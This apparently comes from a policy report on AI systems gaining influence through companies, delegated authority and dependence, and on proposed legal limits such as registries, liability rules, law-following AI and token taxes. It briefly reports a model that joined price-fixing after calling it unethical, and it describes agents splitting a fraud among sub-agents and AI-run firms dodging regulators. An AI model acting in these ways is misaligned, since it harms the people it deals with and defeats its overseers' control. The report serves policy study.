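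Some workers cope well without AI. Wu cites research which found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study which found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had no significant short-term effect on programmers' output overall. But ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and few programmers had been using it long enough to forget how to work without it.

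### Why the numbers can mislead

AI agents are hard to count because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI system's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. Thin identity is enough to total what a company's agents spend, but measuring how concentrated their influence is requires thick identity. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each use one agent. A standard index of concentration squares each agent's share and adds the results. Ten independent agents score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while ten copies that always decide alike count as one agent and score 1. Researchers could estimate where real copies fall between these extremes by giving them the same decisions to make and comparing their choices.

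An agent that controls $1 million may only be carrying out its owner's wishes, so measuring the agent's influence requires separating it from the owner's. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index that subtracts what a person achieves with AI advice from what they could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals. If the advice leaves them better off, the index shows no loss, even if they follow it blindly.

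*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. The paper is about bystanders, but its measure also works for owners. Suppose the wholesaler's owner is equally likely to choose any of four stock plans. If each plan leads to different stock in the warehouse, her choice carries two bits of information about the result. If the agent replaces whichever plan she chooses with the one it prefers, her choice carries no information about the result, even if the firm makes more money.

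Companies may be reluctant to disclose how they use AI, because competitors could learn from the figures and an injured customer could use a record of unchecked decisions in court. Southside would also have good reason not to publish its test results. Some companies couldn't give accurate figures even if they wanted to. Shelby points out that AI often comes inside a product a firm has bought, or in a process that one team has changed without recording it centrally. Developers have better records, but each sees only the use of its own models and has a commercial interest in how the results look.

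*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Wages and layoffs are especially likely to change too late to warn them. Measuring how well people work without AI should give an earlier warning. For example, Norway's national endoscopy registry already tracks how often doctors find polyps of at least 5 mm, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses this measure to look for changes in skill.

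Early warning matters most if people regain skills more slowly than they lose them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegates work to AI for ten years needs centuries of practice to recover. That is hard to believe for any skill that survives in textbooks or in other countries, but it is plausible that recovery is slower than loss, and repeated tests could check for this. If Southside had run its test every year, it might at some point have found a drop of 40 operations and a recovery time of ten days. Taking scheduling back would then have cost about $1 million, the most Southside was willing to pay.

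## What limits have been proposed, and would they work?

A hospital can test whether it depends on an AI system, but someone still has to decide how much dependence to allow and enforce that limit. Lawyers, economists and AI developers have proposed rules about who is responsible for AI-run companies, what those companies may own, how AI agents identify themselves and behave, and how much a country may rely on them. Most were designed to prevent harm or crime, so they do less to limit influence gained lawfully.

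### A responsible human in every company

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that people should keep control of AI systems, and they warn against companies run only by machines. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that Hoel and Aguirre want every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does.

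Hoel and Aguirre's main argument is that nobody in an AI-run company could go to prison, so the company would weigh only the profit from breaking the law against the likely fine. They imagine a group of thousands of such companies registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files lawsuits, moves that company's assets to other members and forms new companies to hold them.

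The two concede that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. *Human Indignity* (2018) predicted that AI systems would use human figureheads, and human-run companies have long used them. A 1998 review for the British government estimated that the 575 or so residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships.

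Limiting how many companies one person may be responsible for would help. India already lets a person be a director of no more than 20. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year could spend 100 hours on each of 20 companies, but only four on each of 500. At a salary of $100,000, however, supervision would cost each company $5,000 a year instead of $200, and many very small businesses could not afford $5,000.

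The law would also have to define real control. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026) suggests that the owners of an AI-managed company should monitor it closely, approve certain matters themselves and keep the power to remove the AI manager. These requirements are sensible, but the kitchen-equipment wholesaler could meet all of them in the fifth year, when its owner could no longer afford to remove her agent. The rule would ensure that somebody could be taken to court, even if no human could run the business.

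### California's ban on blaming the AI

One rule about responsibility, California's AB 316, is already in force. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The governor signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect the following January.

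California's legislature acted before any court had ruled on the defence that a company's software made its own decision. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives an example of how the law should work. A company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a car that uses the software speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian must still prove that the company was careless, but the company can't use this defence.

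TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that companies might have to pay however careful they had been. The final text largely addresses this objection by letting defendants dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the blame belongs to someone else. But this means a company that can't say "the AI did it" may still say that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, and that excuse will sound more plausible as AI systems become more independent.

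AB 316 gives companies a reason to supervise their AI agents, which should slow the transfer of decisions to them where mistakes injure people who can sue. It has no effect where nobody has a legal claim, as when the wholesaler's buyer retired and no one left at the firm knew how to order stock.

### Registries and identity checks

Liability is of little use to someone who can't find out whose agent harmed them. Chan et al. (2024) propose in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, should have its own identifier, as each aircraft does. They think the case is strongest for systems that make payments or contact people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it. Governments could also count identifiers to see how widely agents operate in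 high-risk settings, which would fill some gaps in today's data.

Identifiers would be especially useful when an agent divides a task among other agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that if an agent created 40 others and gave each a harmless-looking part of a fraud, identifiers could connect them all to the original. But criminals could steal identifiers or use them to find targets. Websites that also serve people and ordinary software would struggle to require an identifier from every visitor.

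*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each agent together with the person or company that answers for it and the documents that set its authority, because knowing that an agent took part in a transaction doesn't reveal who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule that requires providers of certain high-risk systems to enter themselves and their systems in a public database before selling them. One entry can cover a product that thousands of firms use, so the database can't show which firm's agent placed an order.

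Some agents may have no owner to register. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues compare AI agents to dogs, which medieval English law treated differently according to how dangerous and how tame they were. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026), they propose a "digital collar" that names the responsible person and describes what the agent can do. An ownerless agent could form a company instead, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. They hope ownerless agents would do this to get access. That depends on keeping unregistered agents off the network, which would be difficult when an agent can operate a web browser much as a person does. Letting ownerless agents form companies would also give them a lawful way to hold wealth, which is one of the routes to influence that a limit ought to close.

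Arbel and colleagues, who proposed the A-corp, argue that a voluntary registry would fail. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, have no chance to choose a registered agent. Some agents would lie about their registration, some customers would prefer not to know who they were dealing with, and money launderers would want the secrecy. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register and businesses to check, and would penalize either for failing to do so. The business would see only that the registration was valid, as a shop does with a credit card, and investigators could obtain the owner's name if they needed it. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance and health care.

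Banks are the most practical place to enforce such rules, since they already have to identify their customers. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, could get banks to refuse companies that no human controls. But in March 2025 the US Treasury moved in the other direction by exempting companies formed in the United States from having to report their real owners to the government. An agent could also avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, although it would still need suppliers and landlords who accept it.

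### What AI-run companies may own and spend

Capital requirements make a company keep enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that these requirements fail when an owner can create companies at almost no cost. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), companies keep most of the protection from liability even when each has only a few units of activity.

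A New York taxi owner did something similar with human drivers. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man badly injured by a taxi found that the owner had divided the fleet among ten companies with two taxis each, and insured each taxi for only the required minimum of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. Suppose an AI-run business divided 1,000 delivery robots in the same way, under a rule that required $10,000 of capital for each robot. A single company with all the robots would have $10 million and could pay a $5 million claim in full, but a company with two robots would have only $20,000 to pay the victim.

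Arbel and colleagues doubt that splitting would be worth the cost, pointing out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Their argument may hold for a large firm with a reputation to protect, but the taxi case suggests that it applies less to small firms whose victims never chose to deal with them.

Zucca's other objection is that many AI-run companies rely on the same model, so one defect could cause harm in all of them at once. Insurance rules often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose a defect has a 0.4% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, which is too rare for such a rule to cover. The expected harm is $4 million a year. But a company with $20 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $80,000 a year, and it has little reason to spend more than $80,000 a year on prevention.

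Zucca proposes adding up the liabilities of all companies under common control, making developers pay for harm from defects in their models, and requiring developers to hold capital for this purpose. Similarly, banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors must usually keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that a developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss its customers couldn't pay. This would be a large change, since developers now bear only a small fraction of such losses. The proposal would also require a reliable way to find out which companies the same owner or AI system controls.

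Even well-designed capital rules would not stop a careful company from growing, and a rich one would meet them most easily. A legislature could instead cap what an AI-run company may own. Earlier laws limited other owners that never die. England's Statute of Mortmain (1279) restricted gifts of land to the Church, partly because lords collected payments when a landowner died and a monastery never did. Lawyers avoided the restriction by having other people hold land for the Church's benefit, until Parliament prohibited this in 1391. A modern cap would encourage similar arrangements. It would also fail to cover the wholesaler's agent, which owns nothing, unless it counted money that an AI system controls for someone else.

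A related idea is to limit what a company may do. Brensing (2026) would place AI systems in companies with a fixed purpose, and is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. British company law once restricted every company to the purposes in its founding document, so lawyers began listing a wide range of businesses. In *Cotman v. Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords held that a rubber company could underwrite shares in an oil company because its listed purposes were broad enough. A regulator would have to approve the purposes of AI-run companies to avoid the same result.

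**Political spending.** Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, warns that Argentina's planned non-human corporations could donate to political campaigns. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, raises the same concern about American companies and super PACs. Hoel and Aguirre propose requiring a human in control, but that human could still approve whatever donations the AI system recommended.

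In the United States, a direct ban on election spending by companies would conflict with *Citizens United*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suggested a way to avoid that conflict in 2025. States decide what powers companies have, so a state could stop giving them the power to spend money on elections, and could apply the same limit to companies from other states that operate there. The plan covers all companies, but a state could try it on AI-run ones first. Courts might still treat it as a restriction on speech.

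Not everyone wants such a ban. *Personhood for digital minds is good* argues that governments let companies lobby because it makes economic policy more rational, and that similar representation for AI systems could help too, though it accepts that corporate lobbying doesn't purely benefit consumers. A spending ban also wouldn't address the most direct form of influence, because a chatbot that advises millions of voters can influence them without buying advertisements.

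### Rules for the AI systems themselves

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose training AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would do anything their principals asked, including things a human official might refuse to do. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. They think the proposal matters most in high-stakes settings such as government, where agents should follow at least the core of constitutional and criminal law.

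Today's models can read and interpret laws, so developers don't have to translate each law into code. If training models to obey the law worked, it would rule out fraud, cartels and tax evasion as ways for them to gain wealth. It would also stop an AI system that planned to grow lawfully and break the law once it was strong enough.

But an agent that always obeys the law can still accumulate influence. It could take over the wholesaler's purchasing, recommend that the owner leave the buyer's job vacant, and write to Congress in favour of looser rules. If Congress loosened them, the agent could lawfully do more. Preventing this would require a further rule that covers influence itself.

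Developers have written rules against seeking power into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or other resources. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. It also asks Claude to refuse power it shouldn't have and to cooperate with ways of taking power back.

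These rules target a system with aims of its own, and they leave a large gap. The wholesaler's agent never needed an independent goal or unauthorised power, because its owner approved every extension of its role. A rule that dealt with this might read:

*An agent may gain money, access or authority only for its principal and only as far as the task requires. It must not make itself harder to replace, and it must tell the principal when replacing it would become difficult.*

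Under this rule, the agent could use the bank account because it needed access to pay suppliers. It would have to keep its notes in a form that a human buyer could use. When the buyer retired, the agent would have to tell the owner that nobody else could now place the orders, so she could decide whether to train someone. This warning is probably the most useful part of the rule because it would burden her very little.

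The phrase "as far as the task requires" is weaker, because if the owner tells the agent to make the firm as large as possible, nearly any gain counts as required. The rule also can't limit the combined effect of many agents. If a million firms each let one buyer retire after a proper warning, the country has a million fewer buyers even though every agent followed the rule.

All of these rules depend on training, which doesn't always work. Claude Fable 5, for example, called price-fixing unethical and later found reasons to take part in it. The developers' documents are also voluntary, and anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain the model to ignore the rules.

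### Being able to do without AI

Several proposals aim to preserve a country's ability to switch AI systems off. Some opponents of AI rights fear that such rights would make this illegal. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law would allow a mandatory off-switch even if courts recognised some future AI systems as persons. Their switch would suspend a system and store its weights and current state so it could be restarted after a safety review. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their legal argument is persuasive because courts already balance individual rights against public safety. However, a legal right to switch a system off would be of little use to a hospital that would lose 7,200 operations by doing so.

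**Token taxes.** Governments could depend less on wage taxes by taxing the use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose research on a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers usually charge for. With a 10% tax, an AI company would pay ten cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit.

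AI companies could understate the number of tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check their count. It would first test the count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. The check wouldn't cover models that firms run on their own computers, a problem Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved.

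The tax is better suited to raising money than to slowing the replacement of workers. Suppose the wholesaler's agent uses $20,000 worth of tokens a year and does the work of a buyer who earned $60,000. A 10% tax would add only $2,000, so the agent would still be far cheaper. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt sales to businesses, to avoid discouraging investment, so the wholesaler might pay no tax. The tax could even strengthen a government's interest in AI, because tax revenue would rise as people used more AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act while they still have reasons to look after citizens.

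One proposal is for more people to own shares in AI companies, so that fewer depend on wages. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but in 2016 its governor cut the payment roughly in half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Money in people's own names is harder for a government to take back. The US government has begun putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, though the sum is small and the children will have almost no say in the companies they partly own.

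Governments could also require courts, hospitals and ministries to keep enough people who can work without AI. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but someone can be competent to oversee a system without being able to do its work. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s. It started again in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation, which it could do because some people still knew how. A rule to preserve skills would need regular tests in which staff do real work without AI. Otherwise, emergency plans might rely on skills that staff no longer have.

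### Costs and looser jurisdictions

The table compares the proposals by the source of influence they would affect, assuming that governments or developers enforced them.

| Proposal | Wealth held through companies | Delegated authority | Persuasion and politics | Being hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible human | Someone answers for its use | Slows the handover if control is real | Little effect | No effect |
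| AB 316 | Makes harmful growth costlier | Rewards supervision where victims can sue | Only where a victim can prove harm | No effect |
| Registries and bank checks | Show who is behind a company and can cut it off | Show whose agent acted | Could reveal AI lobbyists | No effect |
| Capital rules with combined liability | Make risky growth costlier | Reward supervision | No effect | No effect |
| Asset caps | Direct limit, if splitting is prevented | Only if they count money an AI system controls | Less money to spend | No effect |
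| Ban on political spending | No effect | No effect | Stops spending but not advice | No effect |
| Law-following AI | Stops illegal gains | Stops illegal orders | Stops illegal campaigning | No effect |
| Rule against seeking influence | Stops gains the task doesn't need | Stops unneeded authority | Could stop unrequested persuasion | Gives the owner a warning |
| Token tax | Small effect | Small effect | Keeps some revenue for the state | No effect |
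| Wider ownership | Spreads profits more than control | No effect | People have more money to defend their interests | No effect |
| Keeping human skills | No effect | People can take decisions back | Officials can check advice | Direct effect |

The difficulty of replacing an AI system gets the least attention, although it made the wholesaler's arrangement irreversible in practice. Only a rule about how agents behave and the upkeep of human skills affect it directly. This may be partly because the other limits mostly respond to wrongdoing, and nobody does anything wrong when a skill disappears.

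Every limit also has drawbacks. A small AI-run shop might offer a village services that no human business could provide profitably, and having to pay a responsible human $5,000 a year could force it to close. Registration exposes more data to theft, and strict liability might delay a medical tool that would save lives. Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, so badly designed rules could leave a few large companies in control of more AI than before.

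The costs of such limits also give companies a reason to move. New York capped the capital of most business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890, but by then New Jersey was attracting large companies with looser laws. In 1913 New Jersey tightened its own rules under Governor Woodrow Wilson, and many companies moved to Delaware. They could do so by filing papers, without moving their factories. An AI-run company could move even more easily, because it may have no staff or offices.

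A government can reduce this problem by applying its rules to every company that does business in its territory, as Hoel and Aguirre propose. The EU's data protection law already covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. This approach works best on companies that need local customers and banks. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they haven't settled how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

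Powerful countries may also resist on their companies' behalf. Canada planned to start collecting a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, but withdrew it at the last moment after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by the leading AI countries among the objections to a token tax, and a small country that adopted a token tax alone could face the same pressure.

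Preserving human skills requires less international agreement. A hospital can have its schedulers plan one day a month by hand regardless of other countries' rules, and its patients are unlikely to leave for a foreign competitor. A manufacturer that sells abroad has less freedom, because its customers can buy from a rival that doesn't pay workers to practise manual skills. Its government could cover the cost, as governments already pay employers or reservists for time spent in military training.
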